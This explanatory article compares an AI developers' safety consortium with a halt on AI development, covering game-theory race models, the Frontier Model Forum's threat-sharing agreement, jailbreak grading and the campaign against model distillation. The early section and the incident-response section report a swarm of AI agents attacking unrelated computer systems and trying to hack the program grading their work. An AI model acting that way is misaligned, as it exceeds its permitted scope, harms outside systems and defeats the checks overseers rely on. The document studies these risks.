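# An industry consortium for AI safety as an alternative to halting AI development

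## What a safety consortium is and how it differs from a halt

An AI safety consortium is a standing body through which competing AI developers share safety information, set common standards or coordinate oversight. Some supporters present it as an alternative to a halt, or moratorium. A halt aims to stop everyone from pursuing some class of AI development, either for a fixed time or until developers meet stated conditions. Pacing, an option between the two, means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

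The companies concerned are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are mentioned most often. They make general-purpose models, which are programs that acquire their abilities by training on enormous quantities of text and other data, whereas older software followed instructions that engineers wrote one by one. The same model can answer a medical question, write software or, when set up as an agent, work through a long task on a computer with little supervision. Its developers do not know in advance everything it can do and find out by testing it, so nearly every proposal for cooperation or restraint depends on tests.

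One danger is misuse, where a person gets a capable model's help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Another is loss of control, where the system itself causes harm by doing something its operators never asked for. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that is just as misaligned (as far from what its makers intended) could be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

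Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little or no human work, would make both dangers harder to manage because capabilities might grow faster than anyone could study them. Amodei writes that it has already begun across the industry and that progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026. People disagree about how soon the full version might arrive. In November, *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported guesses as early as the summer of 2027.

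People who share these fears draw opposite conclusions about what to do. If nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than its makers, building one risks everyone's life, and the natural demand is to stop. Scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders made that demand in an open letter in October 2025. Nolan (2025) reports in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* that they wanted a ban on developing superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could exceed the intelligence of all humanity, until it is reliably safe and controllable.

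Amodei agrees with much of what supporters of a halt say about the danger, but he opposes a halt. He argues that refusing to build AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He also thinks a delay is worthwhile only if researchers can use the time. In his view, the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world, so a pause then would have taught researchers little about controlling stronger ones. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from the models of 2026, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A supporter of a halt can reply that the models worth studying are already misbehaving, and that a plan to study them while building better ones assumes the research will keep up.

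Both camps agree that a developer that slows down alone mostly loses its place to a rival. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging that no single company was in a position to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* makes clear that they asked for the means to slow development, not for a stop or a pause. Any remedy therefore has to cover several companies at once. The two camps disagree about whether the companies can arrange that largely among themselves or need a law or a treaty.

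### The ladder of cooperation

Cooperation among developers ranges roughly from steps that require the least from a company to steps that affect its core business.

At the lowest level, developers publish their safety research for anyone to read. The industry's existing association, the Frontier Model Forum, does much of its work at this level. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes papers on how to test models for biological risks and on the level of ability that should trigger extra safeguards. The Forum also runs a $12 million research fund, whose grantees include the makers of a 322-question test of how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses.

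Some findings are dangerous to publish. A working method for bypassing a model's safeguards helps attackers as soon as it is published, before developers have written a fix. At the next level of cooperation, developers therefore confidentially warn their rivals about flaws, attacks and worrying new abilities. In March 2025, the Forum's members signed an agreement to do this.

Developers can cooperate more closely by testing one another's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published what they found. A company gives up more this way than by sending a warning, because a competitor's staff learn how its product fails and it can't choose which failures they look for.

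When consortium members only share information, each is free to ignore what it hears, but common standards set rules for what members do. A standard might, for example, bar members from releasing a model until outside testers have examined it for certain abilities. If the examination takes six weeks and cannot run alongside other work, it delays each release by six weeks. Standards can therefore slow development somewhat, even when nobody describes that as their purpose.

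The strongest measures are agreed slowdowns. The milder form is pacing, in which members limit how fast capabilities grow and use the time for safety work. The stronger form is a coordinated pause, in which several developers stop specified work once an agreed condition holds. In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett (2023) tie that condition to tests for dangerous capabilities, which they found earlier calls for a moratorium had not done.

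### Where the ladder meets a halt

Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Three months earlier, in June 2026, two of his colleagues at Anthropic had gone further. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who lead the company's internal research and its policy work, argued for a globally coordinated agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow, the development of new frontier models. An article in Lawfare quotes one leading developer as saying it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

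If every frontier developer in the world joined such an arrangement and a test result triggered the pause, it would be hard to tell from a moratorium while it lasted. The ban that the October 2025 signatories wanted also resembles a consortium's pause. It would cover only superintelligence, so a company could comply and keep selling much of what it already makes, and it would end once its condition was met.

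Whether a consortium is an alternative to halting is a matter of degree. A confidential warning about a security flaw is not a halt, but an industry-wide pause is one, at least for the work it covers. Even a consortium that agrees to such a pause differs from a moratorium in its reach and in the burden of proof. It binds only those who consent to join, and they can leave unless the law says otherwise, whereas a moratorium aims to bind the unwilling as well.

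The burden of proof matters at least as much. A coordinated pause lets work continue until a test finds something alarming, while a conditional ban stops work until somebody demonstrates safety. The two rules may have nearly the same effect where tests reliably detect a danger. If the tests miss it, members of the consortium keep working while companies under the ban remain stopped. The choice between the two proposals therefore depends in large part on how much a reader trusts the tests.

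### Four kinds of body

Writers use "consortium" for organisations that have little in common beyond having several members, and their differences determine what each can achieve.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association. According to its own news list, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The founding announcement, published by Google as *Frontier Model Forum*, listed four objectives: safety research, best practices, sharing knowledge about risks, and support for applications of AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. The Forum has since dropped the last objective, and its page *Our mission* now lists three mandates: identifying best practices and supporting the development of standards, advancing the science of AI safety and security, and helping companies, governments and researchers share information.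 It concentrates on severe risks, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for non-profits that serve the common interests of a trade, such as business leagues and chambers of commerce. Charities fall under 501(c)(3). Member companies fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives make up the board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. The Forum states that it does not lobby. Its operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. That is enough to bring experts together and pay for reports, but it would cover little of the cost of an inspectorate for the world's largest AI projects. Nothing in the three mandates gives the Forum power to inspect or punish members.

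A standards body writes safety rules for its members and may test whether they comply. The Forum supports standards but does not enforce them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a separate standards body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they modelled it on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. The planned body's enforcement powers were still unspecified in late September 2026.

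In a joint research laboratory, members do scientific work together and share staff and computers. Proposals for such a laboratory are often called "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states built and fund together. The psychologist Gary Marcus made an early case for one in a 2017 *New York Times* essay, though he was concerned more with scientific progress and public ownership than with safety. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues considered a narrower "AI Safety Project", a large international effort devoted only to safety research. They cautioned that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies whose models most need safety work, and that it would depend on those companies for access to the models.

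*Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, goes much further. It proposes a shared laboratory that would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI, with member states enforcing a moratorium on everybody else. Although it is called a consortium, the proposal is stricter than most calls for a halt. It also shows that one design can combine cooperation and prohibition, since a shared laboratory removes the race only if nobody may compete with it.

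Governments can convene consortia as well. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, set up the AI Safety Institute Consortium in early 2024 to bring companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups into work on guidelines and methods of measurement. One member, the software trade group BSA, put the number of participants above 200. NIST's *AISIC Member Perspectives* includes statements from the chip maker AMD, the oil company BP, the Cleveland Clinic, a paediatric mental health company and California's technology department, as well as METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test frontier models for dangerous behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum, itself a consortium, joined as a founding member. This broad membership is useful for drafting guidelines that hospitals and banks will also have to use,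 but it is poorly suited to confidential warnings, because few developers would describe an unrepaired flaw to 200 organisations. The consortium would also be an odd place for a handful of rivals to negotiate an agreement to slow their training runs.

### Timeline

- **July 2019:** Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield publish *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, an early academic case for cooperation on safety between competing developers.
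- **March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter whose signatories ask for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models.
- **26 July 2023:** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announce the Frontier Model Forum.
- **8 February 2024:** The Forum joins NIST's new consortium as a founding member.
- **28 March 2025:** The Forum announces that all its members have signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern.
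- **22 October 2025:** News breaks of the open letter for a ban on superintelligence.
- **28 July 2026:** Employees of frontier developers publish "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports.
- **September 2026:** Amodei calls for pacing and sets out a three-step plan for it.
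- **15 September 2026:** OpenAI confirms that the largest AI companies are working on a joint standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).
- **24 September 2026:** Reporters at The Information, in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, disclose that the three companies intend to launch the body without government oversight, by early 2027 at the latest.

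## Why competing developers cut safety, and what cooperation changes

Most companies that make dangerous products have reasons to make them safer. Customers avoid products that hurt people, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that these incentives are weaker for AI companies. Buyers can't judge how safe an AI system is, and often its makers can't either. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

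Competition weakens these incentives further. Testing uses staff, computers and time that could go into the next model. If being first brings customers and talent, a company that skimps on safety gains an advantage, which gives its rivals a reason to skimp too. In this race to the bottom, each company ends up in roughly the same competitive position as before, but with a more dangerous product.

Competition doesn't inevitably lead developers to cut safety. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, and Askell and colleagues think these companies avoid a race to cut safety mainly because regulation, liability and market pressure already make them bear more of the cost of failures. The pressure to cut safety also depends on how much developers gain from being first. In some markets latecomers do better than pioneers, which makes speed less valuable.

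### A payoff table for two developers

Axios called the developers' position a "classic prisoner's dilemma", a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, though both would gain from cooperating. The table shows an example with invented numbers, where higher is better. Companies A and B each choose to be careful or to rush.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
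| **A rushes** | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 8 by rushing and 6 by being careful. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 0 by being careful. A therefore rushes no matter what it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so each gets 2, though each would have gotten 6 if both had been careful.

Askell and colleagues give a general condition for cooperation. Let *p* be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will be careful. Let *a* be A's payoff when both are careful, *b* when only A is, *c* when only B is, and *d* when neither is. Being careful pays when

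*p·a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p·c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*

With the numbers above, this becomes 6*p* > 6*p* + 2, which is never true. A would rush even if it were certain that B would be careful, so trust won't change A's choice unless the payoffs change.

Suppose customers leave a company that rushes while its rival is careful, so that *c* falls from 8 to 5. Being careful is now A's better choice if *p* is above two thirds. If a careful company also loses less when its rival rushes, so that *b* rises from 0 to 1, *p* only needs to be above one half. If both companies then realise that both rushing is worse than they had thought, and *d* falls from 2 to 1, being careful is better for A if there is any chance that B will be careful. These changes correspond to three of the five factors that Askell and colleagues identify: a smaller advantage from defecting, lower exposure to loss, and a larger shared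 downside. The other two are a larger shared gain, which raises *a*, and trust, which is *p* itself and depends partly on whether A can check what B is doing.

Companies also interact repeatedly, so one that cheats today can expect retaliation later. Askell and colleagues therefore think a single-round model makes cooperation look harder than it is. They also warn that very rapid progress would make the competition more like a single round, because one company could win before the others had time to retaliate. This warning matters more in 2026 than it did in 2019, and recursive self-improvement could produce progress that fast.

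Experiments with people give some support to the idea that players reciprocate. In a typical game, described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two players choose each round between a safe step, worth 1 unit of progress, and an unsafe one, worth 1.5. The race lasts nine rounds on average, and a player who takes unsafe steps risks losing everything at the end. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe step. People playing for small stakes are a poor stand-in for corporate boards, but the result suggests that a consortium should worry about members who fall behind.

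### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders thought competition could improve safety instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts responsible practices and market pressure pushes the others to match them. Rivals can copy the safety techniques it publishes, and its reputation attracts talented people. Amodei writes that when recruits join because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies almost always become much more interested in it.

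In the payoff table, this raises *b*, because a careful company gains recruits and customers even while its rival rushes. The evidence is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. He also admits that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. The mechanism probably works best for practices that recruits can see and rivals can afford to copy. Slowing down is expensive, and Amodei now wants legislation for that.

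### How a close rival forces safety down

The payoff table reduces safety to a yes-or-no choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead lets each team decide how much safety to give up. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That team's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

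Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by *D*. If the second team stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, so the second team's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, which is also roughly its expected payoff if it does so. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader can therefore keep its safety at *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the second team a reason to overtake, and going lower would add danger with no benefit to the leader.

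With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, safety doubles to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. At that level of enmity, a leader that chose a safety of 0.5 would lose, because its rival could expect a payoff of 0.25 by staying behind and almost 0.3 by overtaking. If enmity fell to 0.2, the leader could take every precaution.

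The paper also works out the average danger for different numbers of teams and different states of knowledge. When capability can vary over the same range as safety, from 0 to 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, even their own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
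| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams mean more danger in every case in the table. But in a case the table doesn't cover, where teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams reduce the danger because a weak team that takes risks is less likely to win.

### What rivals learn from one another

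Armstrong and colleagues found that total ignorance is always safest. A team that discovers a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions, while a team that knows nothing is less able to judge when cutting them would help it win. This is an argument against a consortium whose members show each other their test scores. But frontier developers test their own models constantly, so they can hardly avoid knowing their own strength. Their choice is between keeping their results private and sharing them (the bottom two rows), and sharing is safer when enmity is moderate.

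Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) reach a similar view in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models states racing for a military technology. Rivals who can see each other's capabilities may compete less if they are far apart, but may cut safety drastically if they are close. Even so, openness is usually less risky than secrecy. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes the exception as a highly rivalrous race in which cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

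Even a safety warning can reveal a company's progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a company that finds proof of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish a warning. A warning lets defenders protect themselves. But advanced projects produce dangerous findings more often, so a competitor may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up. Companies with the most valuable leads have the most to lose if competitors speed up, so they stay silent more often.

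That fear has some basis. OpenAI reported starting work on the famous Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Yet Ding also finds that when companies warn only to prevent an accident that would hurt them too, voluntary warnings reduce the total risk even though they provoke rivals. Adding a confidential channel makes each public warning less likely to provoke them. Both results support a consortium that passes warnings privately to the people who can act on them.

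### When safer technology tempts racers

Sharing safety research can backfire, even though it looks like the least controversial thing a consortium could do. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper about states, shows how. In its model, two states compete for a decisive advantage from a new technology. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

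Making the most powerful version safer reduces the danger if the states would deploy it anyway, but if they have been holding it back because it is too dangerous, a small improvement may lead them to use it. In one worked example, with enmity at 0.3 and one state ahead, both states always deploy the most powerful version when each use carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Just above 17%, the state that is behind can hold off, and above about 20% the leader can too. Research that lowers the danger from just over 17% to just under it therefore raises the total risk. The added risk comes from states deploying a version they would otherwise have held back, not from faster research, since the model fixes the rate of progress.

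The result holds only if racers were already showing restraint and the safety improvement is too small to make up for losing it. Bitter rivals are more likely to be using their most dangerous technology already, so a safety advance is more likely to reduce the overall danger. Among friendlier rivals, the advance has to be larger to do so. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety findings until the findings can reduce the risk substantially.

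Some of this model fits AI companies. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI system that had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. A slightly better safeguard might persuade a developer in that position to release its system. Companies also probably mind losing to one another less than hostile states do, which makes small advances more likely to backfire. The model fits badly in other ways, because it ends with one decisive victory or a disaster, whereas companies sell a succession of products, can withdraw a faulty one and must answer to customers and courts.

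A newer model, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), does let companies choose their speed. Three developers divide their computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research while AI increasingly automates its own development. In the baseline case, they race through this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Those figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates of the real risk.

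Gan then assumes that safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the developers kept to their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 63%. Instead, they raise the share of computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tries, faster racing cancels 26 to 34% of the benefit, so on these assumptions shared safety research still helps.

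Sharing can also help a weaker company catch up. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) lists this among the reasons a leading country might refuse to cooperate. Whether catching up is dangerous depends on how capable the weaker company is. Stafford and colleagues find that a capable laggard facing a bitter rival cuts corners, much as the losing players in the experiment were more reckless, but becomes more careful once it catches up. A laggard too weak to have a real chance of winning poses less risk if it stays behind.

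### When companies slow down by themselves

Companies that care only about profit may still restrain themselves, since a disaster would end their profits too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can develop at any speed from 0 to 1 while a safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g*. If the more advanced firm goes above the threshold, both firms risk ruin, and the risk can grow as that firm moves further above it. They summarize this risk in a single rate, the effective hazard. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β.

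If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and no arrangement to pace themselves is stable. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is stable and an unconditional race is not. Between those limits, either outcome can last. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1, so a hazard of 0.3 produces a race if it is the same at every distance above the threshold. If safety research speeds up and *g* becomes 0.9, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the same hazard supports pacing. Here faster safety progress encourages restraint because the firms give up less by waiting for it.

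A consortium could matter most between the two limits, where each firm will slow down if it expects the other to do the same. The consortium would need to make that expectation credible, and Fudenberg and Koh recommend using outside evaluators who can see AI models before release. Below the lower limit, meetings and promises achieve nothing. Real developers, unlike the firms in the model, also disagree about how large the hazard is.

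In Gan's results, a rule that binds all three developers and is set to maximise their joint payoff extends the time to the end point from 18 months to 69 and reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. It also cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power, which is closer to a halt than to what most people mean by pacing. A rule that can delay the end point by at most a year leaves the chance of catastrophe at 47%.

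Most of the pressure to race comes from the contest for commercial leadership. Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it removes at least 0.25 percentage points of accumulated hazard. A racing developer will wait only if the month removes at least 8.3 points, and the contest accounts for 7.5 of those points. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers racing and 81% with four or five. One developer that slows down alone achieves much less than the common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

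### What each remedy changes

Sharing tests and research reduces the resources each company needs for safety. If this raises A's payoffs from care in the table by 1 point, from 6 and 0 to 7 and 1, A still does better by rushing, which gives 8 and 2. Sharing would have to add more than 2 points to make care the better choice. Working together may also reduce enmity. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that joint work gives each company a stake in the others' commitment to safety.

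Gan considers a much more radical kind of sharing, in which every developer publishes its capability findings at once. Nobody can get ahead, so they all slow to the pace the common rule sets. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, teams learn how capable their rivals are but don't become more capable as a result. In practice, publication falls well short of Gan's ideal because it comes late, leaves some research private and reaches foreign competitors.

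A standards body can remove the gain from cutting safety by penalizing companies that rush. With a penalty worth 3 points, the payoffs from rushing fall from 8 and 2 to 5 and −1, and care becomes the better choice whatever B does. But the penalty has to target the right conduct. In Gan's model, when every developer must spend 25% of its computing power on safety, they put all the rest into capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%, compared with 6% under a rule limiting speed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, and Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race.

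Another option is to reduce the number of competing developers. Armstrong and colleagues favour mergers. In its charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and assist it. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a trade in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries.

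A halt prevents developers from rushing for as long as it holds and binds everyone who could race. Safety research can continue during the halt, and in Gan's model a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds, though that figure depends on an assumed rate of learning. Models already in use remain dangerous during a halt, and the race resumes when it ends, with more computing power available than before.

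All of these models treat a company as a single decision-maker that knows the risks and pursues its own advantage. Askell and colleagues doubt this assumption, because employees care about harm, managers may cut safety without noticing, and companies can honestly disagree about whether one of them has broken an agreement. Nobody has measured enmity between AI companies or the size of the prize, so the models are better at showing the direction of a remedy's effect than its size. They also leave out most of the people affected. Gan's common rule maximises the developers' joint payoff, which excludes the public's loss from waiting for better AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to anyone other than the developers.

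## Sharing threat reports, incidents and safety research

A trick that gets past one AI model's safeguards often works on other companies' models too. If the company that discovers it keeps quiet, its rivals have to find the flaw themselves, possibly after someone has used it to do harm. A confidential warning can prevent that, and it is usually much less of a burden for the sender than delaying a product.

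The main channel for these warnings is an agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's members signed in March 2025. The Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on what the companies could tell each other and what legal protection they needed. The agreement is voluntary. The Forum says it "enables" signatories to share information, and nothing the Forum has published requires a company to share what it finds.

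### How a warning travels

Suppose staff at one company notice a group of accounts using similar wording to get help with dangerous biology, which the model should refuse to give. They could also have learned of this weakness in the model from an outside researcher or from their red team, the people a developer pays to attack its own models. Before they can warn anyone, they have to decide whether the agreement covers what they found.

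The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) sets out three categories of information to share. A vulnerability is a flaw in a model or its safeguards. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions, and data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a model's training data. A threat is an attempt to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, and companies can share who they think is responsible and what technical traces the attackers leave. A capability of concern is an ability that might cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

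One discovery can fall into all three categories. In the example, the wording exposes a vulnerability and the people behind the accounts are a threat. If testers find that the model's answers would greatly help someone make a weapon, the company also has a capability of concern to disclose. That disclosure is the most delicate of the three because it gives rivals a hint of how advanced the company's research is.

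Staff also need to judge how serious a flaw is. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a scale for grading jailbreaks that the Forum proposed in November 2026. The grade depends on how much capability a jailbreak gives the user, how wide its scope is and how easy it is to deploy. The Forum modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 so that engineers know which to fix first. A jailbreak that takes an expert hours and unlocks one mildly harmful answer would presumably rank far below a short text that anybody can paste in to remove most restrictions. Without a common scale, recipients have to work out from each sender's vocabulary which warnings are urgent.

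The warning then goes to the other members. In the first year only the Forum's six member companies took part, and the Forum tried to connect the teams that build defences against the relevant risk. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers were outside the group. In February 2026 the Forum announced that it would try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, but in May it still described that expansion as future work.

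The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, describes systems for exchanging material securely while protecting intellectual property and complying with competition law. It does not explain who can open a shared file, how long a recipient may keep it or what happens to a company that leaks it.

The recipient may use a warning only for safety and security, and the May brief lists nine permitted uses. In the biology example, the recipient's engineers could try the same wording on their own model, adjust their filters to catch it and add it to the tests they run before each release. They could look for the same accounts among their own customers. They could also generate artificial examples of the attack and use them to train the model further to refuse it. The list excludes using a rival's warning to make a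 product more capable, but the Forum has not described how anyone would detect a violation.

### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum complains that people use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. It defines information sharing as a continuing exchange in several directions, such as between competitors, that mostly takes place before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is the formal notice a company sends to an authority after an event crosses a defined threshold, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is the emergency work of containing the damage, finding the cause and recovering, and it may involve outside lawyers, forensic specialists and government agencies.

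An incident like the one Amodei described, in which OpenAI's agents attacked unrelated computer systems, could call for three separate responses. Engineers would have to stop the agents, the company might have to report the incident to a regulator, and other developers would want to know what to look for in their own agents.

The Forum wants governments to keep sharing between companies separate from mandatory reporting to officials. It argues that companies would describe fewer near misses to each other if doing so automatically created a duty to report them. It also argues that a very broad definition of "incident" would bury officials in trivial reports, a vague one would lead each company to report different things, and short deadlines would produce unreliable accounts of what happened.

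These are sensible points, but they come from the companies that would have to do the reporting, and most of them would reduce the companies' burden. A near miss reported only through a voluntary channel may never become known outside six firms. A regulator could address the deadline problem by asking for a brief notice at once and a full analysis later. Voluntary reporting works worst when a company has made an embarrassing mistake, which is when disclosure matters most. Only a duty to report, backed by a penalty, gives that company a strong reason to disclose it.

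### What outsiders can see

The Forum says the channel works well. It announced in its February update that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. In its brief three months later, it credited the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

Outsiders can check almost none of this. The Forum has not published the number of warnings, how quickly companies acted on them or any flaw that a member fixed because of one. In 2025 Felstead remarked that very few details of the mechanism were public. The later documents add detail about the rules but hardly any about the warnings exchanged. These statements are consistent with six companies exchanging warnings every day or only a handful of times a year.

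The only exchanges the Forum has described individually date from before the agreement. Its staff arranged for researchers at other companies to get early notice of jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and of OpenAI's reports on people misusing its models. Early notice is useful, but the companies had already chosen to publish these findings, so the examples are little evidence of whether a member would disclose something it wanted to hide.

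Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. Summary statistics would be much safer to release. The Forum could publish how many warnings members sent in each category, how long recipients typically took to respond and what share of warnings led to a change.

Members have used the exchange to develop shared tools, including guidance and test data for "dual-use prompts", which are requests that could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. For example, a question about how a virus survives on surfaces could come from a hospital cleaner or from someone planning an attack. The Forum expects to keep some of its tools private because they would be dangerous if misused.

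### The campaign against copied models

The channel's most publicized use is a campaign against commercial rivals that copy models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies legitimately distill their own models to make small, cheap versions, but a competitor can also collect the answers without permission and gain some of the stronger model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing unnamed people, that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about unauthorized attempts. OpenAI confirmed its part, according to Claw Times, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

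Pooling information makes technical sense here. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI described the methods of six Chinese developers in a joint advisory. The developers spread their requests over many providers and resellers, and their software automatically switches routes when one stops working. Each American company therefore sees only part of the campaign. If one company recognises a network of accounts and describes it to the others, they can search their own records for the same pattern.

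In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By September it was accusing seven Chinese laboratories, and ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) put a single campaign by Alibaba at 151 million exchanges, around nine times February's total.

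Anthropic argues that copying a model is a safety risk because the copy gains the original's abilities without its safeguards. A developer may spend months teaching a model to refuse requests for help with weapons, and a distilled version is unlikely to keep those refusals. Copying also lets weaker developers catch up faster, which gives a careful company less time to take precautions while it is ahead.

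The commercial motive is just as plain. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026) reports that US officials estimate unauthorised copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profits. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* treats the campaign almost entirely as an attempt to protect prices against cheaper Chinese models. The security agencies raise both concerns, warning of a threat to American technological leadership and to security.

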